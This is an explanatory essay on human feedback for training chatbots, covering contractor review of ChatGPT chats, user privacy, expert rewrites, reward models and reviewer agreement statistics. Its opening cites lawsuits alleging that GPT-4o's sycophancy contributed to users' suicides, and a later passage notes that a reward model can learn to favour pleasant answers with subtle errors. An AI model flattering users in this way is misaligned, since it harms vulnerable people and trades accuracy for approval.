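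Reviewers also look for flattery, condescension, emojis and stock AI phrasing. Flattery is a serious concern because several lawsuits allege that the sycophancy of an earlier model, GPT-4o, contributed to users' suicides. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) reports that the rule against posing as human allows ChatGPT to write "I found some information", but not "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like".

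These aims can conflict. If a user writes that their dog has died, "I know what that's like" is warm but untrue, since ChatGPT has never had a dog. Simply listing pet crematoria would be honest but cold. The reviewer has to express sympathy without claiming experience, and two careful reviewers might disagree about which wording does that. One reviewer told 404 Media that the rules kept changing and often clashed, and called the work "very rote". It reportedly pays more than $50 an hour.

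Project Lily's guide mentions accuracy, but reviewers don't grade it beyond flagging obvious mistakes. Tech Times UK takes this as a sign that other teams grade accuracy. If that's right, developers have to combine the two sets of judgments carefully. An answer with a pleasant tone and a subtle error could get a high rating on Project Lily, and a reward model trained only on those ratings would learn to score such answers highly.

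### The users' privacy

People tell ChatGPT things they would tell a therapist or a close friend. Cox saw prompts in which users asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation to itself. Reviewers don't see usernames, but a "user memories summary" above the prompt sometimes describes what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live.

OpenAI told 404 Media that it first runs conversations through a version of Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information. OpenAI acknowledges on its page about the model that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too much or too little, especially in short texts. The guide tells reviewers to escalate any personal information they come across, but they will already have read it.

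Better filtering would also make some answers harder to judge, because the personal details that make the memories summary intrusive also help reviewers spot errors. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know that a user lives in Cardiff can't tell that an answer about English prescription charges is wrong for that user.

When 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats, the company didn't answer, but it pointed to a help page after the article was published. OpenAI's policy states that authorised staff and service providers may access content to improve its models. Users can opt out of having their conversations used for that purpose, but the option is of little use to those who don't know about the practice. OpenAI was more direct with InstructGPT's users, who saw a recurring notice that their data could be used to train further models.

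European law may require clearer notice. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, cites a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. The court held that an organisation must tell people about the transfer of their data when it collects the data, even if the recipient couldn't identify them. Removing usernames would therefore not excuse OpenAI from telling users. However, the case didn't concern OpenAI, and the court didn't settle whether a help page is enough. Anthropic told 404 Media that it uses human review only for users who have switched the setting on, and that it removes account identifiers first. Google's Gemini displays a notice that humans review some saved chats.

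### One rewrite and its records

A rating tells the developers how good an answer is, while a rewrite also shows them how to improve it. Suppose a user asks whether voting should be compulsory, and the model replies:

> Compulsory voting is an attack on freedom. Australia fines people A$200 for missing a federal election. The system does raise turnout.

The first sentence presents one side's opinion as a fact, and the fine is actually A$20. An editor changes the answer to:

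> Opponents call compulsory voting an attack on freedom, while supporters say it makes politicians answer to everyone. Australia fines people A$20 for missing a federal election, and the system raises turnout.

If the editor also scores both versions and gives a reason for each change, this one piece of work produces five records.

| Record | Contents | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Written answer | The question and the rewrite | Fine-tuning the model to imitate the rewrite |
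| Preference pair | The rewrite ranked above the original | Training a reward model, or DPO |
| First marked edit | Opening sentence replaced, reason "slant" | Training a model to find and repair slant |
| Second marked edit | A$200 changed to A$20, reason "false" | Training a model to find and repair errors |
| Scores | Original 2 out of 7, rewrite 6 out of 7 | Training a reward model to predict scores |

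A reviewer who could only choose between two answers might see the original next to one that reads, "Voting is a duty, so it should be compulsory. Australia fines people A$20 for missing a federal election." A reviewer who cares about accuracy would pick the second answer because its figure is right. Training would then move the model towards the correct fine, but also towards the opposite slant, because the choice doesn't record that the reviewer disliked both opening sentences.

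Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) object in *Can AI writing be salvaged?* that reviewers usually have to choose one of two answers even when both are equally bad. An editor doesn't have to accept either answer as written and can fix whatever is wrong.

Even a rewrite doesn't isolate each fault perfectly. The last sentence is the same in both versions, but it still affects training somewhat because a language model calculates each word's probability from all the words before it. Developers can get a more precise signal by applying the edits one at a time, first correcting only the fine and then the opening sentence as well. This gives three versions in order of quality, each differing from the next by one correction. Eight edits would give nine versions and 36 possible pairs, although these pairs would be even less independent than those from a ranking.

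Splitting the edits works only if each one improves the answer by itself. If an editor deletes a claim from the first paragraph and then adds a better version to the third, the text between those two edits is missing the claim.

Treating unchanged text as approved is also risky. An editor may leave in the claim that compulsory voting raises turnout because they checked it, or because they were short of time. A separate box for "checked against a source" would distinguish the two cases.

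### Professional writers' edits

The LAMP dataset (Language model Authored, Manually Polished) applies this idea to creative writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues selected about 1,200 paragraphs from five respected publications, in genres from literary fiction to food writing and internet advice. They turned each paragraph into a writing instruction and had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.1 70B write a new paragraph from it. Eighteen professional writers then edited the model-written paragraphs.

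The writers made 8,035 edits to 1,057 paragraphs, or between seven and eight per paragraph. They worked from a list of seven categories of fault, including clichés and unnecessary exposition, that the researchers had developed with writers beforehand. None of the three models wrote better than the others. When experts compared versions, they tended to rank the paragraphs edited by writers first, those edited by a language model second, and the unedited ones last.

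One published example shows both the value and the danger of an editor's rewrite. The instruction asks for an account of eating at a restaurant with one's father. The model's paragraph opens with the hum of conversation and the clinking of chopsticks. The editor cuts that and adds that the two have been having these dinners since the narrator's mother died. The new paragraph is much better, but the editor made up the death. Making things up is part of writing fiction, but if a model learned to improve dull passages in answers about voting or medicine by adding vivid details, it would be learning to fabricate.

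### A reward model trained on edits

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used a version of LAMP with 1,282 pairs to train reward models for writing quality. Each pair included scores from 1 to 10 for a paragraph before and after editing. The researchers turned each of the 1,000 pairs set aside for training into four examples, for a total of 4,000. In two of the four, the model had to pick the better paragraph, with the order reversed between them so that it couldn't succeed by always picking the second. In the other two, it had to score one of the paragraphs.

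The best model averaged 74.3% on a benchmark of 4,729 judgments about which of two texts was better written. OpenAI's o3 scored 64.3% without special training, and GPT-4o scored 40.9%, which is worse than guessing. These models are now old, but the result still shows that a small model can learn something from a thousand expert rewrites that larger models had not learned.

But the average hides large differences between the five datasets, which it weights equally. The reward model scored 99.8% on a dataset that compared human with AI writing, where telling the two apart is enough to do well. Pangram, a tool that only detects AI text, scored 100% on the same dataset and averaged 65.0% overall. On 300 comparisons between two pieces of human writing, the reward model scored 67.3%. On LM Arena, where members of the public had voted on pairs of AI answers, it scored 51.0%, about the same as chance,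 so the editors' corrections had taught it almost nothing about what the public would choose. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the developers wanted the model to reflect the editors' judgment or the public's.

The researchers also tested the model on new writing. They generated 100 drafts, produced 20 AI revisions of each, and used the reward model to pick the best revision. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, a random revision and the chosen revision, with three writers ranking each set. The chosen revision ranked best, averaging 1.58, against 2.09 for the random one and 2.26 for the draft. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring of two texts only 55% of the time when their scores differed by half a point or less, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points.

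In another test, Chakrabarty and colleagues applied the writers' edits one at a time, as in the voting example. The median score rose by 0.2 with each edit, although the model had been trained only on unedited and fully edited paragraphs. So it had learned, to some extent, to give higher scores for individual corrections. None of this involved factual accuracy or political balance. Factual errors, such as a wrong fine, are harder for an editor to spot than clichés because the editor usually has to look them up.

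### Rewrites in larger systems

Meta added an editing step when it collected preferences for Llama 3, released in 2024. Reviewers compared two answers and recorded how much better the preferred one was on a four-step scale. For some prompts, they then improved the preferred answer, either by editing it themselves or by telling the model how to revise it. Those prompts had three ranked answers, with the edited one first, the original preferred one second and the rejected one last.

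Rewriting the chosen answer is a good use of an editor's time because the comparison has already ruled out the worse one. It also helps when both answers are poor. In the voting example, the reviewer could choose the answer with the correct fine and then rewrite its opening, so that training would no longer treat the opposite slant as the best available result.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data, from 2025, separates criticism from rewriting. People wrote comments on AI answers, and editors revised answers in response to such comments. NVIDIA used the comments to train a critic model and the revisions to train an editing model. When the system runs, a third model drafts an answer, the critic model comments on it and the editing model revises it. This separation makes mistakes easier to trace. If a revised answer still gives the wrong amount for a fine, developers can check whether the critic model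 missed the error or the editing model failed to correct it.

### Cost and personal style

Rewriting an answer takes much longer than choosing between answers. If a comparison takes three minutes and a rewrite takes twenty, for example, then at $50 an hour the comparison costs $2.50 and the rewrite almost $17. A company could buy nearly seven comparisons for the price of one rewrite. The rewrite is worth more if the company needs to know exactly what was wrong with an answer, but comparisons are worth more if it mainly needs to cover many subjects.

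Skilled judgment is expensive even without rewriting. The nine writers who ranked revisions earned $100 for every ten sets, so 300 rankings would have cost about $3,000. Chakrabarty and colleagues kept LAMP's texts to single paragraphs partly to limit cost and fatigue. An editor checking a long answer about tax law would also have to read the sources, and could easily spend an hour on it.

The price makes it tempting to let a chatbot do the rewriting, and Cox reports that some contractors have lost their jobs as a result. The price may also lead a company to rely on a few editors, whose habits then appear in a large share of the data.

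If an editor always changes "however" to "but", that change might appear in hundreds of rewrites, while a correction to the Australian fine appears in only one. The rewrites don't show which changes the editor considered important, and repeated changes are easier to learn, so the model could pick up the editor's prose style and only some of the corrections. Habits that affect balance are more worrying. An editor who always puts the supporters' argument last, where it reads like a reply, could teach the model to do the same, even if none of the editor's sentences are slanted.

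LAMP's reward model shows how a group's taste can become a standard. The 2025 paper describes the paragraphs' editors as MFA students, from graduate creative writing programmes. To help the model recognise better human writing, the researchers added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 published paragraphs by MFA students, each scored 7.5. Nobody judged these paragraphs individually. The researchers based the scores on who had written them, and the model learned from these scores as it did from any others.

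Teams can limit the problem by asking editors to name the guideline behind every change and to leave everything else alone. Developers can then exclude changes that editors marked as matters of style. If two editors rewrote the same sample of answers, comparing their versions would reveal some habits that neither had noticed, but that sample would cost twice as much.

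## How reviewers check one another

A reviewer who overlooks a false claim usually doesn't realize it, so someone else has to check the answer too. Two reviewers can judge it separately, or one can inspect the other's work. If they disagree, they can talk it over or ask a third person to decide. Senior reviewers can also audit a sample of everyone's judgments.

The arithmetic in this section assumes that each reviewer misses 20% of faulty answers and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. These rates are invented, but they make the designs easy to compare.

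### Two independent readings

In independent double rating, neither reader sees the other's verdict. If each reader misses 20% of faulty answers, one reader misses 20 out of 100, and the other misses only four of those 20. This assumes that the readers' mistakes are unrelated and that the team acts on a flag from either reader.

When two people screen medical literature for relevant studies, their mistakes are nearly unrelated. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* cites a randomised trial in which a single screener missed 13.4% of relevant studies and a pair missed 2.5%. If the mistakes were completely unrelated, a pair would miss 13.4% of 13.4%, or 1.8%, which is within the margin of error of the trial's 2.5%.

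Reviewers of AI answers may do worse, because they can share gaps in their knowledge. Suppose that 10 of the 100 errors concern drug interactions that neither reader knows about, and that each reader also misses 10 of the other 90. Each still misses 20, but together they miss all 10 drug errors and about one other, so 11 errors get through instead of four. A third reader with the same background would hardly reduce that number.

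Acting on either reader's flag also produces more false alarms. In this example, the share of sound answers wrongly flagged rises from 5% to almost 10%. Breast cancer screening shows the same trade-off. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms. The first reader recalled 2,928 women for further tests, and 21% of them (616) had cancer. The second reader recalled another 612 women, but only 13% of them (82) had cancer. A false alarm about a chatbot's answer is much less serious, though it can lead an editor to change a sentence that was right.

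### A second reader who sees the first verdict

Showing the second reader what the first one decided is quicker, but it can let more errors through. Suppose the second reader accepts the first verdict half the time. Of the 20 errors that the first reader missed, the second accepts 10 without really checking, judges the other 10 for themselves, and misses two of those. In total, 12 errors get through, three times as many as with independent readers.

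Deference would raise the team's agreement rate, though. Independent readers both catch 64 of the 100 faulty answers and both miss four, so they agree on 68. With deference, the readers agree on 84, so a supervisor who looked only at the agreement rate would choose deference, the worse design.

Doctors defer to one another in this way. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* used data on 1.1 million women from 43 English screening centres, where disagreements between readers went to arbitration. When the first reader had recalled a woman, the second was more likely to do the same if they could see that decision, and their agreement meant the case skipped arbitration. Hiding the first decision lowered the odds of a recall by about 8%, with no clear change in the number of cancers found. The measurable effect of deference was therefore extra recalls, not the missed errors calculated above.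 The wider evidence is mixed. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* cites earlier research in which blinded readers recalled more women and also found more cancers.

An editor checking a colleague's rewrite can read the model's original answer and note its faults before opening the rewrite. This takes a few minutes and preserves most of the benefit of an independent reading.

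### Adjudication by a third person

An adjudicator decides the cases on which two readers disagree. Independent readers disagree on 32 of the 100 faulty answers. An adjudicator who is no better than the readers gets about 26 of these right and six wrong. Together with the four errors that both readers missed, that makes 10 missed errors, compared with four when either reader's flag is enough. But false alarms fall from almost 10% of sound answers to under 1%. An adjudicator who knows the subject and settles 95% of the disputes correctly would reduce the missed errors to about six.

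But if both readers make the same mistake, the answer doesn't go to the adjudicator. Ibrahim, Bessghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Keyword*, tested how often this might happen. Two annotators sorted 1,000 Arabic social media posts containing the word *qalaq* ("anxiety" or "worry") into six categories, such as personal emotion, political concern and humour. They agreed on 511 posts. Two reviewers then checked all 1,000 posts and changed 120 of the 511 agreed labels (23.5%), which they would have missed if they had checked only the disagreements.

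Most of the changes came from overlapping rules in the guidelines, under which a news report could count either as political concern or as "not interpretable", a catch-all category. Of the 120 changed labels, 96 had been in the catch-all. In the other five categories, the reviewers changed only 24 of 322 agreed labels, about 7%. A second reader gives little protection against a badly written rule, because both readers follow the same rule.

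For 80 of the 489 disputed posts, or about one in six, the reviewers chose a label that neither annotator had given. If they could only have chosen between the annotators' labels, they would have had to approve one they considered wrong.

The reviewers overruled 23.5% of the agreed labels, but they may sometimes have been wrong. They had seen the original labels, and one reviewer proposed each final label for the other to check. Another annotator, who labelled 200 of the posts without seeing any earlier labels, matched the final labels only 60.5% of the time. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore call their labels a consensus reference, not an independently replicated gold standard.

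### Audits by senior reviewers

Reading everything twice is expensive, so some teams use one reader and audit a sample. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes how the language-learning company Duolingo did this for a dataset about what a sentence reveals about its speaker, such as whether they are a parent or a vegetarian. One trained annotator per language labelled every sentence. A senior expert then checked random samples and selected cases where a language model disagreed with the annotator. The expert had the final say but kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

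Random audits correct few mistakes directly. If a reviewer makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 judgments and a senior reviewer rechecks 50 of those judgments, the sample will contain about five of the mistakes, and the other 95 or so will stay in the data. Audits are much better at revealing how reliable a reviewer is and what they tend to get wrong. If a reviewer's misreading of one rule affects 2% of their judgments, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one example. If it does, the team can search the reviewer's other judgments for the same mistake.

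Targeted checks find more mistakes per hour but can introduce a slant. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset about whether answers express appropriate values. Five AI models rechecked the answers that human annotators had passed, and if at least four flagged an answer, it went back to the annotators with the models' comments. Answers that the annotators had failed were not rechecked, so the procedure could make the dataset stricter but never more lenient. Similarly, an editor team that rechecked only the answers it had passed as balanced would find slant that reviewers had missed, but not fair answers that they had wrongly marked as slanted.

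### OpenAI contractors who inspect other contractors

Some audits are meant to catch cheating. On OpenAI's projects, contractors inspect one another's work for signs that a chatbot did it. An internal document obtained by Cox bars these inspectors from using detection software such as GPTZero, which it calls unreliable, and from using AI themselves, even Grammarly or machine translation. Instead they look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation such as too many em dashes, and suspiciously fast work. The document tells them, "Judge the overall pattern, not one clue." They must not tell a suspect which signs they found, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

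Inspectors who are unsure often post an example in a Slack channel and ask whether it is AI. One contractor told Cox that the answer is usually yes. The suspicions may usually be right, but knowing that a colleague is suspicious may also influence the replies.

Two of the three OpenAI contractors Cox interviewed said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said it was pretty much the only thing that would get someone removed immediately. Another admitted to using AI for "a little boost" and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of the interviewees, told Cox that it removes people as soon as it confirms they used AI to complete a task.

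Even good inspectors will accuse many honest people if cheating is uncommon. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 contractors use AI, and inspectors spot 40 of them but also suspect 5% of the other 950. They would then wrongly suspect about 48 people, more than the 40 they caught. Keeping the reasons for an accusation secret has a sensible purpose, but it makes a false accusation very hard to answer.

These inspections also don't stop someone from giving bad ratings by hand. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes picked answers at random or deliberately chose the worst one to sabotage the training. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating answers too. Cox doesn't say whether any of this work was for OpenAI.

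A crude saboteur is easy to catch. Someone who chooses at random has a 2% chance of getting at least 15 of 20 test pairs right, and someone who always picks the worse answer will disagree with almost everyone on the clear cases. But a saboteur who works carefully most of the time and only occasionally picks the worse answer looks like an honest reviewer who makes ordinary mistakes. If nobody else rates the same pair, the bad choice enters the training data unchallenged. Because the choices that the reward model gave a low probability change it most in training, a deliberately wrong choice on an easy pair can do more damage than an honest mistake on a close one.

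### Consensus meetings at GlobalLogic

In September 2025 the Guardian published an article by Varsha Bansal about the people who rate Google's AI products, including its chatbot Gemini and the AI summaries in its search results. They work for GlobalLogic, a contractor owned by Hitachi. GlobalLogic divides them into two tiers, generalist raters and "super raters", and some of the super raters have specialist knowledge.

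One worker said the time limit for each task had shrunk from 30 minutes to 15. In that time they had to read, fact-check and rate answers of about 500 words. Time pressure weakens double rating sharply because it affects both readers. If it raised each reader's miss rate from 20% to 30%, two independent readers would both miss 9% of errors instead of 4%.

Under a new Google rule, raters working on Gemini could also no longer skip prompts on subjects they didn't understand, including medical ones. They had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about their lack of expertise. One rater who wasn't an expert had to work on an answer about chemotherapy for bladder cancer, and worried about the patients who might read it. The note is useful only if it leads someone to send the answer to a specialist, because a second rater with no medical training is likely to miss the same errors.

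When two raters gave different ratings, they could hold a consensus meeting. One rater told the Guardian that in practice the more domineering person bullied the other into changing their answer. Antonio Casilli, a sociologist at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris who studies the human work behind AI, said that people with more cultural capital or stronger motivation can sway the decision in such meetings and skew the results.

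Suppose the more forceful reader always wins, whether or not they are right. Of the 32 faulty answers on which the readers disagree, they will then settle 16 correctly and 16 wrongly. With the four that both readers missed, 20 errors get through, the same number as with one reader, so the company has paid for two readings and a meeting without gaining any accuracy. The reader who is right would have to prevail in 80% of the meetings for the pair to do as well as the adjudicator described above.

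| Design | Faulty answers missed | Sound answers wrongly flagged | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 20% | 5% | Anything that reader overlooks |
| Two independent readers, acting on either flag | 4% | 10% | Errors that neither can recognise |
| Second reader sees the verdict and defers half the time | 12% | 7% | Errors that the first reader passed |
| Two independent readers and an adjudicator | 10% | Under 1% | Errors that both readers passed |
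| Consensus meeting won by the more forceful reader | 20% | 5% | Errors that only the quieter reader spotted |
| One reader, with a random 5% audited | 19% | 5% | Errors outside the sample |

Google told the Guardian that its suppliers employ the raters. It also said, much as it had in 2024, that the ratings help to measure its systems but don't directly affect its algorithms or models. This doesn't answer the complaint about the meetings, because ratings are also less useful for measurement if they reflect whichever rater was more forceful. But one rater's description can't show how common the bullying was.

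### Does discussion make judgments more accurate?

Experiments suggest that discussion can help when people exchange reasons and the question has a right answer. For *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (2018), Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues recruited 316 online workers for two tasks. In one, workers used written definitions to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a particular place. In the other, they decided whether a product review was sarcastic. The workers discussed disputed cases by text, under pseudonyms, in groups of up to three. Each person then submitted a final answer without seeing the others', and could call the case "irresolvable".

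On the task about places, workers who discussed the cases became significantly more accurate. Two smaller groups reconsidered their answers without discussion and didn't improve, even though one of them could see how other people had voted. So the benefit seems to have come from the arguments, although the comparison groups had only 26 and 24 people. The scoring also left out answers that workers had changed to "irresolvable", which may have made the discussion group look more accurate than it was.

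When a group started out split two to one, it adopted the majority's answer about half the time. That is some evidence against simple conformity, but the remaining cases include ones the group never settled. Groups were also more likely to settle on a wrong answer when members thought the case needed expertise. This is a problem for raters who can't skip unfamiliar subjects, since two people who don't understand chemotherapy may discuss an answer and only end up agreeing on a mistake.

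In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) got larger improvements by training people to argue. Workers first had to pass a quiz on the rules and practise recognising good justifications. The researchers then paired workers who disagreed to debate in a chat window, where they could cite each rule by a short name. On a similar task about where people had lived, accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for workers who saw only one written counter-argument. On a word puzzle, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%.

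The puzzle result comes from only 12 workers, and the researchers had checked that every puzzle had one best answer. Each discussion about places took an average of 225 seconds of a worker's time, compared with 14 seconds for reading and considering a counter-argument. The workers also did not do significantly better on new questions afterwards. Chen and colleagues recommend saving this method for the hardest cases and for high-stakes decisions. It would work well for factual disputes, such as whether a source supports a claim, but might not for disputes about whether an answer is fair, if the two reviewers define fairness differently.

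Even when there is a right answer, discussion often makes a group's answers worse. In *DELICHESS*, Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose the best of five chess moves, discuss the position in a group and then choose again. A chess engine ranked the moves, and a choice scored 1 for the best move, 1/2 for the second best, 1/3 for the third, and so on. The average score rose from 0.473 to 0.552 after discussion. But of 321 discussions, 157 improved the group's score, 114 lowered it and 50 left it unchanged.

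Growing agreement did not reliably show that a discussion had helped. When more of the group ended up choosing the same move, the score rose in 143 cases and fell in 102. In 60 cases, somebody started with the best move but the group's most popular final choice was different. In 52 cases, a minority started with the best move and the group adopted it. The average score still rose, partly because the gains in these 52 cases were much larger than the losses in others.

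These studies also cast some doubt on the complaint about domineering colleagues. In the chess groups, people who disagreed with the most talkative member were more likely to switch to that member's move if it was the best one, or if that member gave more reasons. How much that member talked had no clear effect. Schaekermann and colleagues found that groups were less likely to reach the right answer when members contributed equally. Both findings are only correlations, but they suggest that a facilitator should ask for reasons and not worry too much about equal speaking time.

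Sharing votes is riskier than sharing reasons. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021), in *The Crowd Classification Problem*, found that when people exchange opinions on a yes-or-no question, the initial majority tends to grow whether or not it is right. People in the minority are more likely to switch, so when most of a group starts out wrong, even more of its members come to agree on the wrong answer.

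Exchanging numbers doesn't always solve this. In an example from Becker and colleagues, a team must decide whether to buy software for $100,000 or build it, and building would cost less. The team's average estimate of the building cost falls from $132,500 to $120,000 after discussion, which is closer to the truth. Yet the share voting against building rises from 60% to 80%, because two people's estimates moved above $100,000. Similarly, a group of reviewers could move towards the right average score for an answer while more of them vote to reject it. Becker and colleagues recommend keeping people independent if the group will vote.

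*Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes experiments in which people saw one another's answers anonymously. The groups' accuracy depended heavily on how "tricky" a question was, meaning how likely people were to answer it confidently but wrongly. Participants who had said they were undecided did most of the learning, which is a good reason for rating forms to include a "not sure" option.

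A meeting can also produce a guideline for settling similar cases in future, which is more useful than a verdict on one case. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), people who disagreed about a case discussed their criteria and then wrote such a guideline. In the Arabic project, an early discussion like this might have exposed the overlapping rules about news reports before two annotators applied them to 1,000 posts.

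### Agreement after seeing the answer

The chess project also shows that an agreement figure can be misleading. Zhu and colleagues trained 12 annotators to label what people were doing in the chat, such as proposing a move or asking for a reason. They measured how well the annotators' labels agreed with a reference set using kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The average kappa was 0.494 at first and rose to 0.884 after the annotators saw the reference labels and revised their own.

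Zhu and colleagues warn that the second figure measures how far people changed their labels after seeing the answers, so it must not be read as independent agreement. They later collected fresh labels for 12 of the finished conversations. Kappa for the three types of label was 0.715, 0.923 and 0.610, an average of about 0.75. The conversations were different, so the comparison is rough, but 0.75 is a better guide to how consistently people could apply the scheme by themselves.

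Agreement can rise simply because people look at the same items again. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), annotators did three tasks twice and agreed more the second time on all three. On a film-rating task, their chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.819 to 0.892. A team that measures agreement before and after a meeting would therefore need a comparison group that reconsidered its ratings without meeting.

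*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports how much its annotators agreed before adjudication, because agreement measured afterward would reflect the consensus they reached by discussion. An editor team can do the same only if its software saves each reviewer's original verdict, even when the reviewer changes it in a meeting.

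## How much reviewers disagree, and why

When two editors choose different answers, one may have been careless, or they may want different things from a chatbot. A supervisor who can't tell which will correct editors who did nothing wrong and miss some careless ones. The first step is to measure disagreement properly, because the simplest measure can mislead.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two editors compare the same 100 pairs of answers and choose the same winner in 76. Their raw agreement is 76%. That sounds respectable, but two people tossing coins would agree on about 50. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

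$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each editor picks each answer. If each picks answer A half the time, they would both pick A by chance in 25 pairs and both pick B in 25, so p_e is 0.50 and kappa is 0.26/0.50, or 0.52. If each picks A 80% of the time, they would both pick A by chance in 64 pairs and both pick B in 4, so p_e is 0.68 and kappa falls to 0.08/0.32, or 0.25, although the editors still agree on 76 pairs.

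For preference pairs, a team can avoid this drop by shuffling which answer appears as A. Shuffling doesn't help with rare faults, such as fabricated quotations. Suppose two editors each flag five of 100 answers, with only two in common. They agree on 94 answers, but on only two of the eight that either flagged. Kappa is 0.37, which describes their work more fairly than 94% agreement does.

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of reviewers, even if each one judged only some of the items:

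$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the disagreement among the reviewers and D_e is the disagreement expected if all their judgments were shuffled at random. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, switched from Cohen's kappa to alpha when they combined four judgments of each item, because kappa compares only two reviewers. Alpha, like weighted kappa, can also count a 4 and a 5 as closer than a 1 and a 5. By a common rule of thumb, data with an alpha below 0.67 are too unreliable to support conclusions.

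For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{reviewers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

The second term in the denominator is large when some reviewers are stricter than others. The third term covers everything else, including mistakes. By the usual convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent. If all the answers are about equally good, the ICC will be low even when reviewers are seldom more than a point apart, because there is little real variation to detect.

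### Three psychiatrists

Qualified people can disagree a great deal. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health problems. The answers came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The psychiatrists scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and the severity of potential harm, without knowing which model had written it. They had first spent 90 minutes going through the scales and practising together.

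The ICCs for the eight factors ranged from 0.087 (boundaries and ethical disclaimers) to 0.295 (active listening), all well inside the "poor" range.

The psychiatrists used different standards to score boundaries. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, while psychiatrist A's scores ranged across 3, 4 and 5. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that A gave a 4. In an interview, C said they gave a high score only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

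Alpha for this factor was −0.203, which means the psychiatrists agreed less often than chance would predict. Jafari and colleagues interpret this as one psychiatrist scoring high where the others scored low, but a difference in strictness can produce a negative alpha on its own. If A gave every answer a 4 and C gave every answer a 2, they would never agree, although two scores drawn at random from all their scores would match half the time. Alpha would be about −1, even though the two had not disagreed about which answers were better. The ICC for boundaries was slightly above zero, so on average the psychiatrists' scores rose and fell together a little.

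Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication would help, because one psychiatrist would have to abandon their clinical philosophy. Their doubt seems too strong in this case. A company could decide whether answers must mention that they come from an AI, and both psychiatrists could apply the rule even if they disagreed with it. Agreement would rise sharply, but that wouldn't show whether the rule was good for patients.

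The study's abstract says the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, but in the full results they disagreed very slightly more about hallucinations. Scores differed from the group's average by 0.602 points for hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), where the psychiatrists agreed most. These results don't support the idea that experts agree most when the stakes are highest. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant, but it is only about a seventh of a point.

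Two details make the low ICCs a little less alarming. Psychiatrist C's scores on both harm factors averaged above 4.7 out of 5, which left little variation for the other psychiatrists' scores to match. The psychiatrists' scores for the severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.914, so they were probably giving one overall impression of risk twice, and the form's eight items may have collected fewer than eight separate judgments.

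Another group of clinicians disagreed more starkly when they rated simulated conversations about suicide risk in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026). In 27.5% of their 229 disagreements, one clinician chose "Best Practice" and another chose "High Potential for Harm". This was the most common kind of disagreement, ahead of milder ones.

### Experts judging proposals

Experts in other fields also struggle to agree. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had an AI model write 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each proposal. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, to avoid counting agreement produced by the discussion.

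The researchers agreed on 53% of comparisons before discussion, barely above the 50% expected by chance, and on 49% after. Agreement was clearly above chance, at 68%, only when a researcher had discussed the proposals and reported strong confidence.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 comparisons in which a confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of these choices. The estimate combines scores from different people because, in many of the comparisons, no other researcher had scored both proposals. The more usual method gives 83%, but they could apply it to only 50 of the 92.

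The 77% figure greatly overstates how often these researchers agree in general because it comes from cases selected for expert agreement, though selecting cases this way is sensible when building a test. After discussion, only 65 of 353 comparisons were made with strong confidence. In a breakdown by person, one researcher made 30 of 58 such comparisons, and that researcher's agreement with others rose only from 59% to 62%.

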